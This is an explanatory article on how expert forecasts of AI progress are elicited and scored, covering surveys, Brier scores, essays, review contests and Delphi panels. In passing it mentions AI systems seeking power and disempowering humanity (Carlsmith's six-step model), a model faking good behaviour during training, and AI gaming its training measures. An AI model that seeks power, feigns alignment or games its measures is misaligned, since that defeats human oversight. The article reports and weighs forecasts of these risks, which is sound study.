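# Structured dialogue and debate as ways to elicit expert forecasts of AI progress

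## What experts are asked about future AI, and in what formats

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Governments, companies and funders use them to decide what to regulate, build or pay for. Most of the important questions can't yet be settled with data, so anyone who wants an answer has to ask experts, who disagree, often by decades. An elicitation is any procedure for recording a person's judgement, usually a probability or a date with reasons. The simplest kind is a survey. Researchers have also tried essays, anonymous panels, debates on a stage, recorded dialogues, joint projects between opponents and tournaments with prizes. Most of these are used in the hope that experts will answer better when they have to face each other's arguments than when they fill in a form alone.

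### What an elicitation collects

Experts are mainly asked to commit to an estimate, which may be a probability, a date or a quantity. A careful question gets several estimates from each person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and others. In April and May 2026 the institute asked panel members how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, would exist before 2100, and in what year it would arrive if it did. The second answer is a conditional forecast, one that assumes some other event. The median expert, the one in the middle when the answers are ranked, gave 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance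 of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Summarising this as "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century and the 26-year range between 2039 and 2065.

Panel members also write a rationale explaining their number. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) worked through 1.7 million words of these rationales in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They also found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so even if a panel reached full agreement through discussion, its forecast might still span a very wide range.

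Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained why both numbers and reasons are useful in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Lawmakers who hold hearings on AI risk already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, he said, but they seldom state a figure, which makes it hard to tell where two people disagree. Economists have recorded their expectations of inflation and growth in regular surveys since the 1960s for much the same reason. He added that a policymaker can do little with a bare number from strangers recruited online, and can more easily rely on analysts who can explain the mechanism.

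Surveys usually stop there. They don't collect experts' objections to each other's estimates, because respondents don't see those estimates. Most of the formats below are meant to collect these objections.

Researchers also have to choose whom to ask. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In many studies, the highly accurate forecasters are superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead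 as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, though 300 days is much shorter than the time until 2050.

### Which event, and by when

Current answers vary widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. About six months earlier, the superforecasters on LEAP gave a median of 2047 for AGI.

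The wording explains less of that gap than one might expect. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is an easier standard than beating top experts at nearly everything, and it still gets the later date. (It must also be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, which pulls the other way.)

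In other cases the wording changes the forecast a great deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite one survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and staff checked. The survey's median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which might explain some of the 69-year gap. But they also report that changing the framing within a single definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, which deployment does not explain.

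Some forecasters give no definition at all. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in his 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", but the report does not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"). Benaich is stricter than most about his own record. He marked his ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and counted a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them held. He can't score "AGI 2027" this way because, without a definition, it has no conditions to check.

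People can interpret the same written definition differently. Karger described a project in which sceptics about AI risk and people worried about it gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. He suspected that the two groups may have pictured different things. The word "timelines", the usual shorthand for these forecasts, is even less precise. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, it can refer to the time until an AI has some particular ability, until AI research runs without people, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone is dead. The forecasting company FutureSearch put fifteen forecasters and groups on one chart in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), but its writer admitted that the common definition was "a bit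 of a stretch" for some of them. The chart left out most of the famous names in AI because they rarely make specific predictions and hardly ever update them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast question resolves when it gets a definite answer and the forecasts can be scored. An election question resolves on election night. LEAP's AGI question resolves if more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. That rule is clear, but it depends on the judgment of the same sort of people who made the forecasts.

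Calibration can be measured only after many questions have resolved. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Groups are fairly well calibrated on ordinary questions. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

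Calibration alone is not enough, because a lazy forecaster can have it. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help with umbrellas. The Brier score catches this. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 20%:

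- if the event fails to happen, the score is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04;
- if it happens, the score is (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's overall Brier score is the average over all her questions, and lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day averages 0.21, while someone who correctly predicts each day as wet or dry with certainty gets 0.

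Because the Brier score squares the error, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q and reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 20%, for example, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, rounding down to zero gives 0.20, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25. Paying forecasters by Brier score therefore gives them a reason to report what they think, at least on questions that will resolve while the prize still matters to them.

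A few AI questions have now resolved. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem within the year (these are a short list of famous open problems in mathematics), according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November, one of Anthropic's in-house mathematicians announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If that proof counts, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which would score 0.16.

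### Little feedback

It is unclear how much a score of 0.90 should count against the people who received it, since a good forecaster's 5% events happen one time in twenty. Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten point out that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a run of misses between 2022 and 2026 may be one large error that shows up in many questions. Others think that superforecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often such things happened in the past and adjust a little, works poorly for AI. The record so far isn't enough to tell which view is right, because correlated questions provide less evidence than their number suggests.

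Nearly all the evidence on forecasting comes from short-range questions, because researchers do not want to wait decades for results. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study that followed forecasts for twenty-five years. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They add that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often reach their ceiling within two years of release, which makes them poor milestones.

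Organisers can ask about the near future instead. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks the longest software tasks that the best model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such quick feedback is valuable, but a forecaster who is right about task lengths in December can still be badly wrong about AGI.

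### Experts with a stake

The people who know most about current AI tend to work for the companies that sell it, or to depend on those companies for access. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside the company. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time. But according to Mother Jones, METR disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate against it.

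Some experts also have a stake in alarming forecasts. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier AI development in the same post as their forecasts. They may well want a pause because of what they forecast, but an expert who has campaigned on a forecast will find it harder to retract.

Experts with a stake in AI should still be included, but their ties should be recorded and they should have to give numbers that others can check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public, who have the least to gain, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers only one short period of unusually fast progress, and the ranking might reverse in a slower one.

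### What makes an objection strong

A strong objection is one that would change the estimate a lot if it were sound, whether or not it actually is sound or impresses a listener.

In the November forecasts, for example, Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason they now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. A critic could object that METR's figure comes from well-specified tests and that the same speed-up would not appear in messier research work. This objection is strong because, if it is right, the forecasters lose much of their reason for the change, but it may be wrong. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar metric, which gives some support to doubts about applying METR's figure to the whole industry.

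If an objector says that a language model does not truly understand what it is doing, a forecaster who counts only the tasks that AI can perform could fully agree and keep the same forecast date. An audience may still prefer this objection.

An interviewer can test the strength of an objection by asking the forecaster to assume it is correct and give a new estimate. If the estimate falls from 50% to 10%, the objection is strong, but if it falls only to 48%, the objection is weak, however well it was put. The size of the change depends on the forecaster's reasons for the first estimate, so the same objection can greatly change one person's forecast and leave another's the same. Critics who haven't read a forecaster's rationale can therefore only guess which objections would matter.

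### Six formats and two tests

An essay is one author's written case for or against an estimate. Members of a Delphi panel estimate anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. In a public debate, two sides argue for opposite answers before an audience. A dialogue is a recorded exchange in which people who disagree try to find out why, and nobody declares a winner. Opponents in an adversarial collaboration agree on a procedure and on what evidence would change their minds. A persuasion tournament is a forecasting contest that rewards both accuracy and rationales that help others forecast better. The table shows the usual version of each format, but organisers vary the details.

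| Format | Do the parties see each other's reasons? | Must they answer them? | Must they give numbers? | Do organisers hide identities? | What brings a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Only if someone writes a reply | No | No | Rarely | Convincing readers, or the judges of a contest |
| Delphi panel | Yes, in summary | Partly: organisers may ask outliers to explain | Yes | Yes | Usually nothing beyond taking part |
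| Public debate | Yes, live | Yes, though speakers can dodge | No | No | Winning over the audience |
| Dialogue | Yes, in full | Yes, by convention | Optional | No | Finding the source of the disagreement |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, in full | Yes | Yes, on agreed questions | Rarely from each other | A result that both sides accept |
| Persuasion tournament | Yes | No, but prizes encourage it | Yes | Varies | Accuracy, and rationales that help others |

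Some of these choices involve trade-offs. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets a company employee give a figure that nobody will take as the company's own, but it also keeps readers from knowing what stake each expert has in the answer. An audience puts pressure on speakers to reply, but also tempts them to give the reply that sounds best.

Two criteria help compare the formats. The first is whether a format brings out strong objections from people who believe them. Someone assigned to argue a side can recite its points but cannot say what would change a believer's mind, and may not know the best evidence for it. The second is whether the format yields estimates that someone can later score, which requires forecasters to give a number for an event that others can recognise, by a date near enough to check. A format can meet one criterion and fail the other.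 Two experts debating on a stage may expose the weakest step in each other's reasoning without giving any probabilities, while a survey can gather thousands of probabilities from people who never hear objections to their views.

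## Essays and the objections they draw

An essay writer has room that a survey respondent lacks. Members of a panel like LEAP explain a number in a few sentences. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took 57 pages to explain his. Joe Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and he wanted the probability that by 2070 people would lose power for good to AI systems they had built. He split the event into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

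- people can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand strategy, and can afford to (65%);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%);
- it is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power than to build ones that have it but look attractive anyway (40%);
- some of the faulty systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%);
- the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%);
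- the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, Carlsmith's original estimate. Because he stated the whole model, a critic can work out which disagreements would change the estimate most. Raising the third step from 40% to 80% doubles the total. Raising the last step to certainty adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, so critics who think Carlsmith too optimistic have little reason to dispute it.

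Few essays include a model this explicit, but the essay form suits any long argument that readers need to reread. That is partly why the scenario *AI 2027* and the sceptical *AI as Normal Technology* became reference points for people who disagree about AI. The drawback is that the author decides which objections to answer.

### The fair-minded author

Readers can often tell when an author has deliberately chosen weak objections, but it is harder to tell when an author who is trying to be fair doesn't know the best one.

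In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025) why his AI timelines had grown longer. He had spent probably over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts and find clips worth posting, and he attributed the tools' failings to basic abilities the models lacked. He rejected the reply that big companies had been slow to use AI because their managers were stodgy.

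Seventeen months later, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thought that models learned poorly on the job and that this held them back, but he had changed his mind about whether AI that is bad at most jobs could take over AI research and so produce systems that are good at the rest. A critic in 2025 could have accepted everything he said about the transcripts and still challenged him on that point, though there was far less evidence for that possibility then.

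An author can lower her confidence to allow for objections she hasn't heard. Suppose she thinks her argument supports a probability of 50%, but that there is a one in four chance that someone has a sound objection that would lower it to 10%. She should then report 40% (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10). But both the one in four and the 10% are guesses. Some authors write out the opposing case, as two journalists did in Understanding AI's *The five most important debates in AI right now* on whether AI would soon improve itself without human help. They can still only include objections they have heard of.

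### Commissioned reviews

Open Philanthropy asked for objections to Carlsmith's draft and published twelve reviews, two anonymous, by philosophers, AI safety researchers, forecasters and others. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to have their review published. The reviewers answered a common survey, giving their own probabilities and main objections, and Carlsmith wrote replies into the text of many reviews. A table listed the reviewers' probabilities side by side, so readers could see at which step two people disagreed.

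Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about AI, wrote one of the sharpest reviews. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low". He objected in part to the report's structure. Carlsmith had listed events that must all happen for disaster to strike, and Soares thought it more natural to see many separate routes to disaster.

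A forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on whether she lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety. Suppose a cautious person gives 80% to every step she is asked about. If she considers six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, she puts the risk at 0.8⁶, or 26%. If she considers six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, she puts the chance of safety at 26% and the risk at 74%. Another reviewer made the related point that a report might push its author, reviewers and readers towards low estimates of risk if it is framed around avoiding catastrophe and doesn't describe how the world reaches a good state.

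This kind of objection is hard for an author working alone to find, because people who accept the list of steps tend to argue about the six numbers, and the objection isn't about any of them. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment gave nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters and added a question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of splitting an event into many steps and getting a total probability that is too small.

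By May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't explain the change in the brief note announcing it, so it's impossible to say how much the reviewers influenced him. The reviews succeeded in collecting strong objections from people who believed them. They were much less useful for scoring, since the forecast concerns 2070 and nobody will be left to score it if the worst happens.

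### Paying people to change a funder's mind

Nick Beckstead worked at the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate and suspected that some of his assumptions were wrong. In *Announcing the Future Fund’s AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead (2022) published his own probabilities and offered to pay anyone who could change them by enough. He had found Carlsmith's reviews helpful "to varying degrees", but thought that none would have won a large prize in the contest.

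| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, does loss of control over it ruin humanity's future? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2100? | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

Converting the probabilities to odds shows how hard these targets were. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. To win the $500,000, an entrant had to cut the odds by a factor of 2.25, and getting below 3% required a cut by a factor of about eight. A single argument rarely shifts the odds that much for someone who has already thought about a question for years.

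Trevor Klee wrote a blog post aimed at the prize, and a reader who worked for another part of FTX's foundation calculated how convincing it would have to be. Klee's argument had two steps, and someone would need to give each a probability of about 95% to move from 20% to 2%. Together, the steps would then rule out about 90% of the ways AGI could arrive in time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90), leaving a tenth of the original 20%. Klee agreed, and added that Beckstead would also have to be sure of every part of his estimate that the post did not address. An essay can be persuasive and still fall far short of this, and usually nobody does the calculation.

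The Future Fund's staff were to judge the entries themselves, since the aim was to change their minds. Beckstead saw why entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the field, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review a selection of popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly passed someone over, it could recommend one of the biggest prizes, worth $200,000 or more. The fund did not promise to read everything and planned to rely on people it trusted to pick out what deserved attention, so an unknown critic first had to become popular among those people.

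The contest was to run until 23 December. On 1 November one entrant posted "AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants", a 47-minute read listed among the entries in EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy ten days later. The fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead added a note to his announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a second contest with $225,000 for six winners, partly so that people who had started work for the first would publish it. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely catastrophe was if AGI came by 2070. An anonymous panel of its own employees judged the essays, and it set no probability thresholds for winning a prize. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges' estimates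 already ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe, so an essay that changed one judge's mind could simply match what another already believed.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Most of the winners argued for later AGI or lower risk. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who shared one of the two first prizes, argued that if investors expected either explosive growth or human extinction within thirty years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be high. Rates were not high, so investors evidently expected neither. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for disputing an analogy with human evolution that some people use to argue that AI's abilities will suddenly improve much faster than its behaviour.

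David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that a model would by default fake good behaviour during training, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff used the record of comparable past events to estimate the risk. Alex Bates replaced the single probabilities in a Carlsmith-style chain with ranges, and found low risk in many possible worlds and very high risk in a few.

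These objections are good, and several are strong, but it is unclear whether they changed any judge's estimate. The funder made changed beliefs the main criterion for its prizes but never published the changes, and Schukraft gave no estimates from before or after the contest. He said that the judges did not endorse every winning argument, that they had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel might reasonably have picked other winners. The funder also gave $75,000, more than any essay received, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a persuasion tournament held in 2022, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

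### Patel answers his readers

Patel's November 2026 essay shows a cheaper remedy, which is to publish, wait for objections and reply to some of them. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argued that AI was close to matching the best human AI researchers and that an intelligence explosion would follow. His main evidence was mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks that this happened because answers in mathematics are easy to check, which lets AI practise over and over, and that much of AI research is like that too. An automated researcher would work at about ten times human speed and never go home, which he reckons at roughly fifty times a human's weekly output. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours a week, against a human's 40, gives 42.)

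In the essay, Patel quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that AI was learning to prove things but showed little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepted this but replied that AI had solved a Millennium Problem without those abilities, and that AI companies care about what makes a model better, whether or not anyone understands why. The reply is a good one, and Ord's point was a weak objection to the forecast because Patel could accept all of it and keep his date.

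Eleven days later, Patel went through some readers' comments with his colleague Max Farrens in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The first came from Jim, who writes on Substack as The 1690 Project. Jim guessed that Patel had no real job in which he used AI every day, "because I do, and this is not what I am seeing at all." Patel agreed with Jim about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that the most advanced models can't edit his videos. But his forecast depends on AI getting good at AI research, after which he expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

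That answers Jim's version of the objection, because Patel would predict his experience at work, but it leaves a harder version unanswered. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did not produce a video editor, so why would the same amount of progress again produce one? The economist Robin Hanson raised the underlying question in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. If intelligence consists of a few general tricks, an AI that masters fields where answers can be checked will soon master others. If it is mostly a large collection of separate skills, gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to other fields. Hanson noted that AI had made little headway in most other jobs. If he is right, Patel's date has to be much later.

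Cindy Wu, writing on X, objected to the word "checkable". She argued that before an AI can improve its score on a measure, somebody has to define the measure so that the AI can't game it. In her view, defining such measures is most of the work of building AGI, and Patel skipped it by assuming that AI would also automate the supply of training data.

Patel divided this into two questions, one about whether good measures exist and one about data. He named several measures: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements found on one measure tend to help elsewhere. For example, researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, and it also proved good at generating images. On data,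 he cited a study he had paid for, which compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In it, better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate it artificially, which takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in other subjects.

The reply deals with about half of Wu's objection. She had said that most of the progress came from data, and Patel's study supports her. It also gives some reason to think that an AI researcher could improve the data. But the study covers public datasets for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wu was also talking about the practice environments in which models later learn to carry out tasks, where the scoring is easier to game. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more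 of these environments than there are today, but that would help only if the scores could be trusted.

He was still choosing which objections to answer, and readers could find others. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam had tried to measure how much each generation of AI helps to build the next, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He concluded that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Naam also saw no sign of faster progress then, a point that METR's November report on Anthropic has since weakened. Even so, if his central figure is roughly right, there will be no explosion, and Patel's one-year leap won't happen either. Noah Smith, who published Naam's piece on his blog, expects AI to look "godlike" by 2040 in either case. The two views could therefore differ by something like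 ten years, which makes Naam's objection much stronger than Jim's.

Smith's Noahpinion essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents both sides and reduces the question to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. An essay and its replies can narrow a dispute this way without anyone having to say how likely each answer is.

### When the essay has a number in it

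Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come as early as 2027. He gives no probability for either date. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, reading "expect" as 60% would give his forecast a Brier score of 0.36, and reading it as 95% would give 0.90. It's also unclear whether "by 2030" includes 2030.

Authors have understandable reasons for writing like this. An essay succeeds when it convinces people, and an author who gives a figure like 60% admits a good chance of being wrong. Essayists also don't have to give a number, as survey respondents do. And an author who has worked out a mechanism in detail may feel there is no honest way to turn it into a number.

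Some essays do give dated probabilities. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a probability of 60% or more that AI research and development would run with no humans involved by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer. The "or more" makes his forecast less precise, and outsiders may need Anthropic's help to tell whether the event has happened. Still, the date is two years away, and a critic can now ask Clark how his 60% would change if Naam were right.

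Numerical forecasts also let readers see how far someone's view has moved. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier given only about a 4% chance to a speed-up like the one that occurred, so both men now have a specific error to explain. Patel changed his mind in the same few months, perhaps by as much, but he described his old view as "at least the better part of a decade". That could mean 2032 or 2036, so readers can't tell how wrong he now thinks he was.

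## Delphi panels

Members of a Delphi panel have to give a numerical forecast, whereas an essayist can leave one out and choose which critics to answer. The panel also records any changes members make to their forecasts between rounds, without naming them.

The Delphi method began at RAND in Santa Monica, where staff wanted to combine several experts' opinions into one that was better than any single expert's. They practised on horse racing because tipsters published forecasts daily and the results were known within 24 hours. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment that used a series of questionnaires to get "the most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts. Critics have argued about the word "consensus" ever since.

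Four features define the method:

- **Anonymity.** Members answer privately and never learn who gave which answer, so nobody has to defend an old position to save face.
- **Rounds.** Members answer the same questions at least twice and may revise.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds the organisers decide what members see, usually a summary of the group's answers and often some of the reasons.
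- **Statistical summary.** The result is a median or a distribution, so the members don't have to agree on a joint statement.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three defining features of the Delphi method, counting the rounds as part of the feedback. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) lists the rounds separately, which makes four.

### Five forecasters and one milestone

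Suppose organisers ask five forecasters to name the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to run a company's accounts department with no human staff. The answers are 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2060. The median is 2032, and the middle half of the answers, called the interquartile range, runs from 2030 to 2035. The mean is 2037, later than four of the five estimates, which is one reason to prefer the median.

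The organisers then send the results round. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invited anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider her answer. In this example, those are the forecasters who said 2028 and 2060. The first replies that current software already does most of the work. The second writes that tax authorities require a named person to answer for the books, and that legislators will take decades to drop this rule, however good the software gets.

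What happens next depends largely on whether the other four read that sentence. The table gives three invented second rounds.

| | Estimates | Median | Gap between earliest and latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2060 | 2032 | 32 years |
| Round 2, if members see only the numbers | 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2045 | 2032 | 15 years |
| Round 2, if members see her reason and accept it | 2035, 2038, 2040, 2042, 2058 | 2040 | 23 years |
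| Round 2, if members see only the numbers and she drops out | 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034 | 2031.5 | 4 years |

If the organisers send only the numbers, the forecaster who said 2060 learns that she is 28 years away from the median but not why. She may lose confidence and move to 2045, while the others shift by a year or two. The gap then halves, but the median stays where it was. If the organisers also share her reason, some of the others may realise that they had forgotten about the law, or had read "no human staff" more loosely than she did. The median might then move by eight years, which would suggest that her objection was strong.

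She may also leave the panel. Speed and Metwally report that some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of their members between rounds. If members with unusual views are the most likely to leave, the panel will seem to converge even if nobody changes their mind. In the example, the panel that loses its dissenter has the narrowest gap, even though it has heard the least.

The median adds to the problem because it ignores how far out an outlier is. Had she said 2160, the first-round median would still be 2032. This protects the panel from cranks, but it also means that the headline figure reflects almost nothing of what a well-informed dissenter knows. Any influence she has must come through the feedback, which the organisers write. If they reduce her argument to "some members mentioned regulation", the other four have little reason to change their forecasts. Speed and Metwally count this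 among the method's standing weaknesses, since the person who summarises the reasons also frames them.

### Do the rounds improve the answer?

The best-known evidence is a review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). It compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", in which people estimate separately and the researcher combines their answers. Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

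If Delphi were no better than combining separate answers, it would win 12 or more of 14 decided studies less than 1% of the time. The same calculation for five or more wins in six studies against discussion gives about 11%, so that advantage is much less certain. Both figures depend on the studies being independent and on researchers publishing their failures as readily as their successes. A count of wins also doesn't measure how much accuracy the rounds added.

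Rowe and Wright also doubted whether the studies had tested Delphi at all, because the typical laboratory version differed from the original in important ways, including who sat on the panel and what feedback members saw between rounds. The example suggests how much this feedback can matter. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, reports that few studies checked Delphi's answers against the truth, and that those few often left out the conditions a reader would need to know.

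There is much better evidence that the rounds produce agreement. Dalkey reported that in most of RAND's experiments the answers started far apart and drew closer with every round. Harold Sackman argued in *Delphi Critique*, a RAND study from the 1970s, that this convergence was "manipulated group suggestion" and not real consensus. He also cited considerable evidence that experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers in most cases, which would be a problem for a method promoted for the quality of its panel.

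A panel's members can become more accurate on average while its median does not. Suppose AI takes over the accounts department's work in 2040. The five forecasters miss by an average of 11 years in the first round and 7.6 years in the numbers-only second round, mostly because the woman who said 2060 lowered her estimate. The members improved by copying each other, but the median is wrong by eight years in both rounds.

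Now suppose the right answer is 2060. The average error rises from 23 years to 25.6, because the one person who was right has changed their forecast. Rounds help when the people who know most keep their forecasts and the others move towards them. An organiser can encourage that by circulating reasons, but she can't tell from the forecasts alone whether it has happened.

### Agreement is weak evidence

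Combining many estimates works because people's independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared mistakes don't, however many people or rounds there are. People who forecast AI progress read the same reports and follow the same few benchmarks, so a panel of fifty may contain only a handful of independent opinions. If the leading forecasters who gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem within the year had spent three more rounds on the question, their estimates would probably have converged, but there's no obvious reason to think they would have become more accurate.

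Successive rounds also make the experts' opinions less independent. Five people who separately arrive at 2033 provide more evidence for that date than five who arrive at it after seeing that the median is 2033. A reader shown only the final round can't tell which happened, so organisers should publish the first round as well as the last.

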